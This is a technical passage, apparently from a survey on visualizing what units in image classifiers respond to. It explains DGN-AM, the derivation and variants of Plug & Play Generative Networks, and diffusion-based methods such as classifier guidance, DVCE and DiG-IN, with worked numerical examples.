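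The images can still be useful without the correlation, because activation is a poor measure of how informative an image is. Fooling images produce very high activations, and a human viewer learns almost nothing from them. But the objection shows that a recognizable image needs separate evidence that its content matters to the unit.

Choosing settings by eye adds a further prior, because it favors some images for reasons unrelated to the unit. For example, a unit might respond to patches of striped orange fur wherever they occur. One combination of settings produces scattered patches, and another produces a whole tabby cat that activates the unit equally. A person choosing the better-looking result will keep the settings that produced the cat. Readers may then conclude that the unit detects cats, even though the whole cat reflects the generator's training and the person's preference.

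This effect has limits. The authors describe choosing settings for each generator, not for each unit, so the choice could favor whole objects in general but could not put a candle in the image for the candle unit. It also did not force every image into a conventional shape. In the 120 images they published for randomly chosen output units, many of the dogs were blobs of texture without four legs.

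The settings still affected how the images looked. *Plug & Play* describes the original DGN-AM recipe as carefully tuned for image quality, with few steps and a step size that shrinks during the search. Running DGN-AM for much longer at a constant step size gave slightly worse images. Settings are especially a problem when comparing networks, because one network's images may look worse only because its settings were less suitable. The survey notes that different architectures often need different settings to give their best images. One precaution is to choose the settings on one group of units, keep them fixed for the units under study, and publish the activations with the images.

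### The same picture from different starts

DGN-AM's main failure is that searches from different random codes often end at nearly the same picture. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the images in the *Plug & Play* paper differ slightly in viewing angle and may contain two or three flowers, but nearly all are close-ups of a single plant on a green background. Random photographs from the same class vary much more. Longer searches did not help, because they kept producing the same image after many steps.

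Nothing in the objective rewards variety. The search adds no random noise after the start, so it cannot leave a peak in the objective once it reaches one. The decay pulls every code toward zero, but removing it did not solve the problem. Erhan and colleagues saw similar convergence in 2009 without a generator, so the generator cannot be the only cause.

The narrow result is to some extent correct, since the search looks only for images that strongly activate the unit. The cardoon images closely resemble the nine training photographs that activate the unit most, and those photographs also resemble each other. But a unit can respond strongly to several kinds of image. The survey describes a CaffeNet unit that responds to both human and lion faces, and a search that always ended at a human face would miss the response to lion faces.

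When searches converge on similar images, the result can also seem better supported than it is. Ten searches with the same generator, settings and objective share the same biases, so if the generator adds a green background to one cardoon, it may well add one to all ten. Their agreement shows that the search is stable, but not that the background is necessary to activate the unit. The *Plug & Play* method produces more varied images by replacing the simple restraints on the code with a learned prior and adding a little noise at each step.

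## Sampling varied images of what one unit responds to

*Plug & Play*, by Nguyen and colleagues, introduced the plug and play generative network (PPGN), which replaces DGN-AM's search for one high-scoring code with random sampling. PPGN is meant to sample from the whole range of realistic images that the target network would assign to a chosen class. It is called "plug and play" because a researcher can swap in a new target network without retraining the generator.

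### From two probabilities to an update rule

The derivation starts from the joint probability of an image $x$ and a label $y$:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\, p(y \mid x).$$

The target classifier supplies $p(y \mid x)$ but not $p(x)$, the probability of the image itself. Noise that the classifier calls a cardoon has a high $p(y \mid x)$ but a tiny $p(x)$, and for a photograph of a truck the reverse is true. The product is large only for an image that does well on both. If we fix the label to one class $c$, Bayes' rule gives the distribution that PPGN is meant to sample from:

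$$p(x \mid y = c) \propto p(x)\, p(y = c \mid x).$$

Nobody knows how to draw from this distribution directly, so PPGN builds a chain of images, each a slightly changed copy of the one before. The classic method, Metropolis-Hastings, adds random noise to the current image and compares the probabilities of the new and old images. The chain always moves to the new image if it is more probable, and moves half the time if it is half as probable. In the long run, the chain visits images in proportion to their probability.

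This has two drawbacks for photographs. The steps are small and undirected, so the chain takes a very long time to get from one kind of image to another (statisticians say that it mixes slowly). The method also needs the value of $p(x)$, which is usually impossible to compute. Langevin sampling helps with the slow mixing by adding a push toward higher probability:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{s^2}{2} \nabla \log p(x_t) + N(0, s^2).$$

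Here $\nabla$ stands for the derivatives with respect to all the pixel values, and $N(0, s^2)$ is random noise with standard deviation $s$. The exact version of the sampler tests each new image and sometimes rejects it. Rejections become rarer as the steps get smaller, so Nguyen and colleagues drop the test and accept every step. This makes the sampler approximate, but it can now run without computing $p(x)$, using only the gradient of $\log p(x)$.

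Taking logarithms also turns the product into a sum, and the two gradients can have separate weights:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y = c \mid x_t) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

The prior term, with weight $\epsilon_1$, moves the image toward realistic images of any kind. The condition term, with weight $\epsilon_2$, is the gradient of the log-softmax and moves the image toward those that the classifier assigns to class $c$. The noise keeps the chain from settling in one place.

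Strict Langevin sampling leaves no freedom here, because it requires $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_2 = \epsilon_3^2 / 2$. Nguyen and colleagues found that choosing the weights separately worked better. But this changes what the chain samples from. Matching the new rule to the Langevin formula shows that, for small steps, the chain's target is

$$q(x) \propto \bigl[\, p(x)^{\epsilon_1}\, p(y = c \mid x)^{\epsilon_2} \,\bigr]^{2 / \epsilon_3^2}.$$

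A large $\epsilon_2$ gives the classifier's output far more weight, and very small noise concentrates the chain near the peaks of the distribution, much as an ordinary search would.

### Earlier methods as choices of weights

Older methods can be compared by their three weights, written as $(\epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \epsilon_3)$. Plain activation maximization, which produces fooling images, is $(0, 1, 0)$ because it follows the class gradient with no prior and no noise. Equivalently, its prior treats all images as equally likely, so $\nabla \log p(x)$ is zero everywhere.

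Methods that shrink the image slightly at every step are $(\lambda, 1, 0)$. Suppose $p(x)$ is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on zero with variance $v$. Then $\nabla \log p(x) = -x / v$, and absorbing the constant $v$ into the weight gives

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \lambda)\, x_t + \nabla \log p(y = c \mid x_t).$$

So decay amounts to a belief that pixel values cluster around zero, which is a very weak description of photographs. Blur, jitter and total variation are also priors in this scheme, though some of them have no formula for $p(x)$ and simply replace $x_t$ with a cleaned-up copy. DGN-AM is $(\lambda, 1, 0)$ again, applied to the code instead of the pixels. (In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues list the condition weight first, so the plain search appears there as $(1, 0, 0)$.)

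None of these methods adds noise, and each uses either a handwritten prior or no prior. PPGN needed a way to learn $\nabla \log p$ from data.

### Learning the gradient by removing noise

A denoising autoencoder is an autoencoder that receives a photograph with random noise added and learns to return the clean photograph. If $R$ stands for the whole network, encoder and decoder together, training lowers the average of $\lVert R(x + n) - x \rVert^2$ over photographs $x$ and noise $n$. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that for Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best possible $R$ satisfies

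$$\frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2} \to \nabla \log p(x) \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0.$$

The best guess at the clean image is an average of the clean images that could have produced $x$, weighted by how probable each one is. If more probable images lie to one side of $x$, the average lies on that side too. The correction $R(x) - x$ therefore points toward more probable images.

Suppose the data is a single number whose clean values follow a bell curve with mean 1.2 and variance 1, the added noise also has variance 1, and the network receives 2.0. Because the two variances are equal, the best guess is halfway between the input and the mean, at 1.6. The correction is $-0.4$, and dividing it by $\sigma^2 = 1$ leaves $-0.4$. This equals the slope of the log-probability of the noisy values at 2.0, which is $(1.2 - 2.0)/2 = -0.4$ because they have variance 2. The slope for the clean values at 2.0 is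 $-0.8$.

A denoiser thus estimates the slope for data blurred by noise, not the clean data, as *Estimating High Order Gradients of the Data Distribution by Denoising* (2021) explains. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the estimate in this example would be $-0.79$, close to the clean value. The theorem also assumes a network with enough capacity, unlimited data and perfect training. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) traces the idea to a 2011 paper by Vincent, which established the link for one kind of denoising autoencoder.

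Researchers now call $\nabla \log p$ the score, and it became the central quantity in diffusion models. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) trained a network to estimate the score and then made images with Langevin steps. *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (2022) derives the same connection between denoising and the score for diffusion models. Its denoiser takes the noise level as an input, so one network handles noise levels from heavy to almost none, whereas the PPGN autoencoders worked at a single level. *Distributional Shrinkage I* (2025) constructs more accurate denoisers from the score and its derivatives. Guidance in a diffusion model adds a condition term to the score, much as PPGN does.

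### One step in numbers

Most versions of PPGN apply the update to a generator's code. The *Plug & Play* paper writes the code as $h$ (the formulas for DGN-AM above call it $z$). With the denoiser's correction in place of the score, and $\sigma^2$ absorbed into $\epsilon_1$, the rule is

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \epsilon_1 \bigl( R(h_t) - h_t \bigr) + \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(y = c \mid G(h_t))}{\partial h_t} + N(0, \epsilon_3^2).$$

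Take one entry of the code with value $h = 2.0$. The denoiser returns $R(h) = 1.6$, the class gradient is 0.3, the random noise for this step happens to be 0.02, and $\epsilon_2 = 1$. With a prior weight of 0.1, the new value is

$$2.0 + 0.1 \times (1.6 - 2.0) + 0.3 + 0.02 = 2.28.$$

With a prior weight of 1, it is

$$2.0 + 1 \times (1.6 - 2.0) + 0.3 + 0.02 = 1.92.$$

The class gradient pushes the entry upward in both cases, and without any prior the entry would reach 2.32. The weak prior barely changes this, but the strong prior reverses the direction and moves the entry toward a value more typical of photographs in general. When this happens across thousands of entries, the image loses the features that identify its class and becomes generic.

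### Four versions

Nguyen and colleagues built four versions of PPGN, which differ mainly in where the prior term comes from. They also reran DGN-AM for comparison.

| Version | Source of the prior term | Prior weight | Condition weight | Noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGN-AM, rerun | None | 0 | 1 | $10^{-17}$ | Realistic, but stays at one image |
| PPGN-x | Denoiser for images | 1 | $10^5$ | 25.6 | Blurry, hardly changes |
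| PPGN-h | Denoiser for codes | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | $10^{-5}$ | Much like DGN-AM |
| Joint PPGN-h | Generator plus encoder, trained with noise | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | Training noise on code, pool5 features and image | Changes fastest, better images |
| Noiseless Joint PPGN-h | Generator plus encoder, trained without noise | $10^{-5}$ | 1 | $10^{-17}$ | Best images, changes slightly more slowly |

PPGN-x applies the rule directly to pixels, without a generator, and uses a small denoising autoencoder trained on ImageNet as the prior. This replaced a handwritten prior with a learned one, but the images grew blurrier as the chain ran and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps.

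PPGN-h moves the chain from pixel space to the code space of a DeePSim-style generator. A seven-layer network learns to denoise fc6 codes by compressing their 4,096 numbers to 500 and expanding them again. The chain moved faster than in pixel space and the generator removed the blur, but the images were no better or more varied than DGN-AM's. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the denoiser had learned a poor model of which codes are realistic, although larger denoisers had not worked better.

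For the Joint version, Nguyen and colleagues set $R(h) = E(G(h))$, since the generator followed by the encoder already maps codes to codes. This prior pulls a code toward the one obtained by generating an image from it and encoding that image. To make the pair a proper denoising autoencoder, they added noise to the code, the pool5 features and the image during training, and gave the generator a fourth loss for reconstructing the fc6 code. Adding more noise made training unstable. With these changes, the chain moved much faster and produced better images than in the earlier versions.

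They next removed parts of this recipe to see which ones mattered. The simplest version produced the best images. It drops the training noise and the extra fc6 loss, leaving the usual three DeePSim losses. Even without training noise, the generator still reconstructed photographs well when they added noise of up to 20% of the average fc6 activation to a photograph's code. That may explain why the pair still works as a denoiser. But Alain and Bengio's theorem covers autoencoders trained on noisy inputs, so it does not strictly apply to this version.

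The encoder is an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and so is the target network in the main experiments. DGN-AM's partial circularity therefore extends to the prior, which now favors codes that AlexNet's features can reproduce.

### A prior weight of one hundred-thousandth

In the worked example, a prior weight of $10^{-5}$ would shift the entry by 0.000004, compared with 0.3 from the class gradient. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because real class gradients can be much weaker than 0.3. The released code, Evolving AI Lab's *Plug and Play Generative Networks*, includes sample images for three prior weights. The images look more abstract at $10^{-3}$ than at the default of $10^{-5}$, and at $10^{-1}$ the class has no effect on the chain. So the prior seems to start outweighing the class gradient somewhere between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$, which is roughly a hundred to ten thousand times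 the default weight.

Because the prior term has so little influence, the realism must come mostly from the generator. The rerun of DGN-AM supports this, since its images still looked realistic with no prior term at all. The $p(x)$ of the derivation is therefore present mainly in the limits on what the generator can draw. No weight in the formula controls those limits, so setting $\epsilon_1$ to zero does not remove the prior.

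The learned prior affects variety. In one test, the chain started from the code of a photograph, with "planetarium" as the class. With a prior weight of zero, it stayed at essentially one image. With small weights, it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large weight, it moved among generic images.

It is unclear how such a weak term can do this. The noise is probably not the cause, because $10^{-17}$ is too small to change a number near 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic. Perhaps the log-softmax gradient almost vanishes once the classifier is certain, so the prior dominates until the certainty drops again. The paper doesn't test this. On the project's web page, Nguyen and colleagues call the fast mixing "a bit weird and surprising" and acknowledge that they tuned the weights by hand.

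These settings are also far from those of a true sampler. A condition weight of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. For PPGN-h, whose denoiser has $\sigma = 1$, the weights amount to raising the classifier's probability to the power of 100,000 relative to the prior. An image that the classifier rates at 99% would then be hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than an equally realistic one rated at 97%, whereas an ordinary sampler would treat the two almost equally. The derivation shows which terms belong in the update, but the images are not a fair sample of a class.

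Xu, Acuña and Duvenaud (2016), in *Generating Class-conditional Images with Gradient-based Inference*, followed the theory more closely. They used the DGN-AM generator with a simple Gaussian prior on the code, scaled the noise to the step size and kept the accept-or-reject test. Their runs took 6,000 steps, compared with 200 for DGN-AM. The results included a beacon with a sunset behind it and a lipstick surrounded by other make-up, so variety may not require a learned prior, but a few pictures are weak evidence.

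Xu and colleagues also argued that proper sampling makes DGN-AM's clipping unnecessary. Their measurements only partly support this. They used a GAN's discriminator to estimate how likely each image was to be real, and averaged the logarithms of its estimates. DGN-AM with clipping scored $-6.00$, while Langevin sampling scored $-5.53$ with clipping and $-9.79$ without. They describe the scores without clipping as very close to DGN-AM's, but a gap of 3.79 in the logarithm means the typical estimate was about 44 times lower.

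### How varied the images are

Nguyen and colleagues illustrated PPGN's variety with the class "volcano". They ran ten chains of 200 steps each with the Noiseless Joint version, discarded images with a class probability below 0.97, and displayed a random 400 of the rest. The images showed dormant and erupting volcanoes with one or two peaks, above forests or glaciers, under skies ranging from midday blue to black. For "pool table", the colour of the felt, the lighting and the camera angle varied. PPGN's images of cardoons resembled a random selection of training photographs much more than DGN-AM's close-ups did.

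The paper's supplement compares PPGN with real photographs and with AC-GAN, an earlier class-conditional GAN. Accuracy is the share of images that Inception, a Google classifier, puts in the intended class. MS-SSIM measures the similarity of pairs of images within a class, so a lower value means more variety. The last column shows how many of the 1,000 classes have more varied images than the least varied class in ImageNet.

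| Images | Width and height in pixels | Inception accuracy | Similarity within a class | Classes above the variety threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 256 | 76.1% | 0.10 | 999 |
| PPGN | 256 | 59.6% | 0.23 | 829 |
| PPGN, reduced | 128 | 54.8% | 0.25 | 770 |
| AC-GAN | 128 | 10.1% | not given | 847 |

Accuracy is the most useful measure of whether the images show the intended class. AlexNet guided the sampling, but Inception, a different network, still recognized 59.6% of the images. Most of them therefore contain features that more than one classifier associates with the class. Both networks were trained on ImageNet, though, so they may share some quirks.

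By the variety figures, PPGN's images were clearly less varied than real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues describe PPGN and AC-GAN as similarly diverse, based on 829 and 847 classes, but those images differ in size. At equal size, the counts are 770 for PPGN and 847 for AC-GAN, which favors AC-GAN. The table has no row for DGN-AM, so the claim that PPGN's images are much more varied than DGN-AM's rests on comparing them by eye. That comparison isn't a measurement, but it is reasonable evidence because the difference in the published examples is large.

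### A face unit that responds to houses

Varied images are most useful for interpreting hidden units, which have no label to compare the images with. Nguyen and colleagues chose a unit that earlier work had identified as a face detector, unit 196 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer (conv5). A hidden unit has no class probability, so they applied the softmax to all the layer's channels at one position in the image. They again kept only images where the unit's share was at least 0.97.

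The images showed human faces from different angles, with and without hats, as well as masks and the faces of dogs. Others barely resembled faces: one showed something like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch, and several showed houses with windows placed like eye sockets. The released code's examples include a yellow house. The team's earlier method, which started from averages of photographs, also produced varied images for one unit, but their quality was lower.

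The house images are the most informative result. Unit 196 dominated the other channels when the target network processed each image, so the unit does not need an actual face to respond. This holds even if the green-haired image is a badly generated person, since the unit responded to it anyway. The result suggests that "face detector" is too narrow a description, which nine close-ups of people would not have revealed.

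The softmax compares unit 196 with the other channels, so a high share does not show how strongly the unit responds. If the other 255 channels were all at zero, an activation of about 9 would give a share of 0.97, even if the unit could go much higher. The mix of images also depends on the starting codes, the weights and the generator's training photographs, so a large number of dogs would not show that the unit prefers dogs.

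The idea that the windows matter comes from people looking at the pictures. Covering the windows in real photographs of houses would test it. PPGN could help because it can fill a hole in a real photograph while the rest stays fixed. Nguyen and colleagues removed a 100-by-100-pixel patch from images 227 pixels wide and had PPGN fill it in for classes such as "junco" (a small bird) and "bell pepper". The new content usually suited the class but often joined badly with its surroundings until they added a penalty for mismatches outside the patch. They filled patches only for class units. Doing the same for a hidden unit would confine the generator's contribution to the patch.

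### Unrecognizable images with good captions

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the classifier with LRCN, a captioning network trained on captioned photographs to predict a description of an image. The condition term then raises the probability of a whole sentence. PPGN often drew what the sentence described. It could draw cars in red or blue as requested, and it distinguished between oranges and a pile of oranges.

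Some of the other images were unrecognizable, yet the captioning network gave the requested caption a high score. PPGN's prior on realistic images is supposed to prevent such fooling images, but it only makes them less common. The generator can produce blurred and jumbled pictures as well as realistic ones, and a prior weight of $10^{-5}$ does little to suppress such a picture when it scores highly on the target network.

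The paper offers three explanations: the gradients for the 10 to 15 words of a caption may conflict, gradients may degrade in such a deep combination of networks, and the captioning network is easy to fool. The last is plausible because LRCN receives only AlexNet's 1,000 class probabilities, not the image, so any picture that produces the right mixture of probabilities will get the caption. Nguyen and colleagues suggest improving the results with further priors on the step from image features to language. These might well produce better pictures, but they could also hide how easily bad ones fool the captioning network.

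## Steering a diffusion model with a unit's gradient

The *Plug & Play* experiments combined the class gradient with a small denoising autoencoder that had little influence on the image. A diffusion model is a far better denoiser and builds the whole image by denoising, so a researcher can add a unit's gradient from the start. This is difficult because the early images are mostly noise, while the target network learned from clean photographs.

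### The denoising chain

Training starts from a photograph $x_0$ and adds noise to it in $T$ small steps. Each step shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds noise with variance $\beta_t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\; \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ now stands for Gaussian noise with variance 1. Adding Gaussian noise several times is the same as adding a larger amount once, so a single formula leads from the photograph to any step:

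$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1-\beta_k).$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 after the first step to almost 0 after the last. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise $\epsilon$ from the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ by minimizing the average of $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2$.

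To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise $x_T$ and works backwards. At each step it draws $x_{t-1}$ from a Gaussian with variance $\Sigma_t$ and mean

$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}} \left( x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \right).$$

In other words, it subtracts a little of the predicted noise, rescales the result and adds a small amount of fresh noise.

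Classifier guidance steers this chain toward a class $y$ by shifting the mean:

$$\mu_t' = \mu_t + s\, \Sigma_t\, \nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t).$$

The diffusion model supplies the prior and the classifier supplies the condition, as in PPGN. The guidance scale $s$ sets the strength of the condition.

### A target network that learned from clean photographs

The formula needs the classifier's gradient at the noisy image $x_t$. In *GradCheck*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) tested classification of such images using artificial pictures, each showing one of four kinds of sports ball on a white background. A classifier trained in the usual way recognized 99.2% of clean pictures but only 26.65% of noisy ones, hardly better than guessing. Its gradients at successive denoising steps were nearly perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are.

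Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with photographs of faces in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*. A classifier's accuracy on one facial attribute fell to chance within the first quarter of the 400 noising steps. Their noise schedule implies that at the end of that quarter the photograph still has a weight of about 0.88 in the mixture and the noise about 0.48, so the classifier fails long before the noise covers the picture.

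One remedy is to train a classifier on noisy images. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (2023) notes that this often takes too many resources and that very few such classifiers are publicly available. A more basic problem for studying units is that retraining produces a different network, whose units may not respond to the same things as the original's.

The usual solution leaves the target network alone and gives it an estimate of the clean image. Solving the formula for $x_t$ for the photograph, with the predicted noise in place of the real noise, gives

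$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Suppose $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, one pixel of the noisy image has the value 1.2, and the predicted noise there is 0.6. Then

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{1.2 - 0.866 \times 0.6}{0.5} \approx 1.36.$$

The estimate becomes less accurate as the noise increases. In this example, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise shifts the estimate by about 0.17. With $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, near the start of generation, the same error would shift it by about 1. The estimate is also close to an average of the photographs that could have produced the noisy image, so early estimates are blurry. *ExpertGen* (2025) reports that methods based on these estimates get unreliable guidance at most steps and typically need complicated optimization to compensate.

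### Adding the gradient at every step

With the one-step estimate, guidance for a chosen unit works as follows:

1. Start from pure noise $x_T$.
2. Run the diffusion network on the current image $x_t$ to get the mean $\mu_t$ and the estimate $\hat{x}_0$.
3. Run $\hat{x}_0$ through the target network and read off the unit's activation $a(\hat{x}_0)$.
4. Backpropagate from the unit through the target network and then through the diffusion network, to get the gradient with respect to $x_t$.
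5. Add $s\,\Sigma_t$ times this gradient to $\mu_t$, and draw $x_{t-1}$ around the new mean.
6. Return to step 2 until $t$ reaches 0.

For a class unit, most published versions use the logarithm of the class probability as $a$. *GUIDE* (2024) adds the gradient to the predicted noise instead of to the mean.

The guidance scale is hard to set. For a pixel with a mean of 0.50, a variance of 0.01 and a gradient of 2, a scale of 1 moves the mean to 0.52, a small shift compared with the step's standard deviation of 0.1. A scale of 10 moves it to 0.70, two standard deviations from the original mean. *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) found that raising the guidance strength alone often makes the process unstable, because the guidance pushes the image away from realistic pictures faster than the denoiser can correct it.

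In *GradCheck*, Vaeth and colleagues measured how much the one-step estimate helps. They generated 64 pictures with each method and counted how many the guiding classifier assigned to the intended kind of ball. With the ordinary classifier and no estimate, the share was 15.6%. The estimate raised it to 39.1%. Adding Adam, an optimizer that uses running averages of the gradient to keep its direction steadier, raised it to 85.9%. Adam without the estimate made no difference, presumably because the gradients it averaged were meaningless.

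The same classifier guided and judged the images, so an image with an invisible perturbation would count as a success by this measure. However, a separate measure of how closely the generated images resemble real ones also improved, from 126.5 to 24.3 (lower is better). The method works for sports balls on white backgrounds, but ImageNet is much harder.

### High activation with almost no visible change

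A classifier's output can change a great deal when an image changes too little for a person to notice. Researchers call images altered in this way adversarial examples. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. If changing one value by a single brightness level (out of 255) raises a unit's activation by 0.0001 on average, changing all of them by one level, each in the right direction, raises it by about 15.

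Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. Their method, DVCE, edits a photograph so that a classifier assigns it to a different class, while changing as little else as possible. It adds noise to the photograph up to the halfway point of a 200-step chain, then removes the noise under guidance that raises the log-probability of the new class and penalizes distance from the original. DVCE divides the gradients of these two terms by their lengths, so one pair of weights works for different images and classifiers. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet without labels, so it cannot add a feature just because the feature belongs to the chosen class.

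Photographs edited with Swin, an ordinary classifier, hardly changed, even though Swin received the one-step estimate. For example, its confidence that a photograph of a ladybug showed a weevil reached 0.99 with almost no visible change to the insect. The same procedure, including the distance penalty that favors small edits, produced visible and meaningful changes with an adversarially robust classifier, which had learned from images altered to fool it. The DVCE paper attributes the difference to ordinary classifiers' noisier and less meaningful gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) likewise describes robust classifiers' gradients as aligned with human perception.

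DVCE therefore uses a robust classifier to help explain an ordinary one. At each step, the program computes both gradients. If the angle between them is more than 30°, it replaces the robust classifier's gradient with one in the direction

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\, \hat{v} + \sin 30^\circ\, \hat{w}_\perp.$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction of the target classifier's gradient, and $\hat{w}_\perp$ is the direction of the robust classifier's gradient component perpendicular to $\hat{v}$. A small step along $u$ always raises the target's log-probability, because $\cos 30^\circ \approx 0.87$ is positive. With this change, Swin's edited images did show features of the new class.

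This makes the pictures readable but weakens them as evidence about the target. The component along $\hat{v}$ produced almost invisible changes when used alone, so the visible features may come mainly from the robust classifier, while the target's own gradient raises the confidence. The paper also compares three ordinary classifiers and suggests that changes to roofs and towers are the most prominent feature in all their images for "church" and "stupa". All three sets of images used the same robust classifier, so it could be the source of the similarity.

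*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) avoids the second classifier by computing an adversarial change through a diffusion model. The diffusion model filters out noise-like changes, so the method does not depend on how robust the target is.

### Searching through the whole sampler

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, replace guidance at each step with a search over the diffusion model's inputs. They use Stable Diffusion, so the chain runs on the compressed image $z$. They also use a sampler called DDIM, which adds no fresh noise:

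$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; \hat{z}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\; \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, C).$$

Here $C$ is the text conditioning, the embedding of the prompt. DDIM computes the one-step estimate $\hat{z}_0$ and mixes the same predicted noise back in at the next, lower noise level. In the example above, if $\bar\alpha_{t-1} = 0.36$, the new value is $0.6 \times 1.36 + 0.8 \times 0.6 \approx 1.30$.

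Because nothing after the start is random, the starting noise and the conditioning fully determine the image. The whole sampler is then a generator with a code, and activation maximization can proceed as in DGN-AM:

1. Choose an initial prompt, embed it and draw the starting noise $z_T$.
2. Run all the denoising steps and decode the result into an image.
3. Run the finished image through the target network and read off the activation.
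4. Backpropagate through the target network, the decoder and every denoising step.
5. Update the starting noise and the conditioning, and return to step 2.

The search can change both the conditioning and the embedding of an empty prompt separately for each denoising step. Stable Diffusion predicts the noise both with the prompt and with the empty one, then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. With 25 denoising steps, the search adjusts about three million numbers, compared with 4,096 in DGN-AM. The altered embeddings need not correspond to any words.

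The search probably works mostly by changing the conditioning. To compare classifiers, Augustin and colleagues used 15 updates, with a step size of 0.025 for the embeddings and 0.00025 for the starting noise. Adam typically changes each number by at most about the step size per update, so an entry of the starting noise could move by only about 0.004 in total, while its standard deviation is 1.

| | Gradient at each denoising step | Search through the whole sampler |
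|---|---|---|
| Input to the target network | One-step estimate, blurry at first | The finished image |
| Memory | One denoising step and the target network | Too much to store directly; recomputing intermediate results makes it manageable |
| Time | One run of the sampler, with a backward pass at each step | 15 to 20 runs of 20 to 25 steps, each with a full backward pass |
| Control | One guidance scale; cannot revise earlier steps | Any differentiable objective; each update can revise the whole image |

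The memory entry for DiG-IN depends on gradient checkpointing, in which the program keeps only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others during the backward pass. This saves memory but requires more computation, and the gradient is still exact. Guidance requires less computation, but *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization* warns that a gradient computed from the one-step estimate may point in a different direction from the gradient for the finished image.

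An exact gradient doesn't prevent invisible perturbations. In DiG-IN, Augustin and colleagues rely on the diffusion model as a strong prior and also average the objective over 16 random crops of the image at every update, with slight noise added to each crop. This should remove much of the effect of perturbations that depend on exact pixel positions. In their example, the averaged gradient was concentrated on the bird, while the plain gradient was scattered across the image. The averaging removes the need for a robust classifier and makes invisible perturbations less likely, but it doesn't rule them out.

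### Four neurons for water

The main DiG-IN experiment on hidden units studied the last layer before the classifier's outputs in an SE-ResNet trained on ImageNet. For each unit, CogAgent, a vision-language model, listed the objects in the five training photographs that activated the unit most. Stable Diffusion then made eight images of each object, and the object whose images activated the unit most on average became the initial prompt.

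Four of the units responded to different kinds of water. Each responded strongly to its own synthesized images but not to those made for the other three. For several of these units, the winning word was "water". Images from that prompt alone activated them much less than the best training photographs did, but after the search, the images activated them more than those photographs. The paper also shows units for piles of reddish sand, for larger chunks of it, and for yellow, withered or green leaves.

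The initial prompt already mentioned water, so seeing water in the images is weak evidence. The differences between the four sets are more informative, because the same generator and similar prompts produced them all. But an invisible perturbation aimed at one unit might also activate that unit and not the others. Testing the units on real photographs of each kind of water would help show whether the visible differences matter.

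The results also depend on what Stable Diffusion can draw. The images for one unit have badly drawn hands and feet, a well-known weakness of the model, and the authors warn that the search may miss concepts that Stable Diffusion hasn't learned. Their images are meant to show one thing that activates a unit strongly, not everything that does.

Another experiment first found inputs that made Stable Diffusion reproduce a real photograph. It then searched for changes that raised or lowered a unit's activation, while a penalty kept the main object the same. For a unit linked to the class "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. For a unit linked to "prairie chicken", raising the activation added dry grass, and lowering it removed the grass. The classifier's confidence in the animal also changed a lot, although the animal hardly changed.

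Applied to the lawn mower, this method would add and remove the lawn while leaving the mower in place. This is more informative than a single picture of a mower on grass because it links a change in the lawn to a change in activation. Other background details may change too, so the link is not conclusive.

The authors checked eight units with heatmaps showing which image areas contributed to each unit's activation. For four units that earlier researchers had linked to backgrounds, 77% to 86% of the contribution came from outside the main object. For four units linked to the objects themselves, the share was 31% to 50%. The penalty protects the object and so encourages changes to the background, which should raise the share for every unit but doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

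### Images on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN can also search for images that separate two classifiers, $f$ and $g$, by maximizing

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x).$$

The search starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the name of class $y$. Content that raises both classifiers' probabilities equally does not increase the objective, so the search has to find something that only one classifier classifies as $y$.

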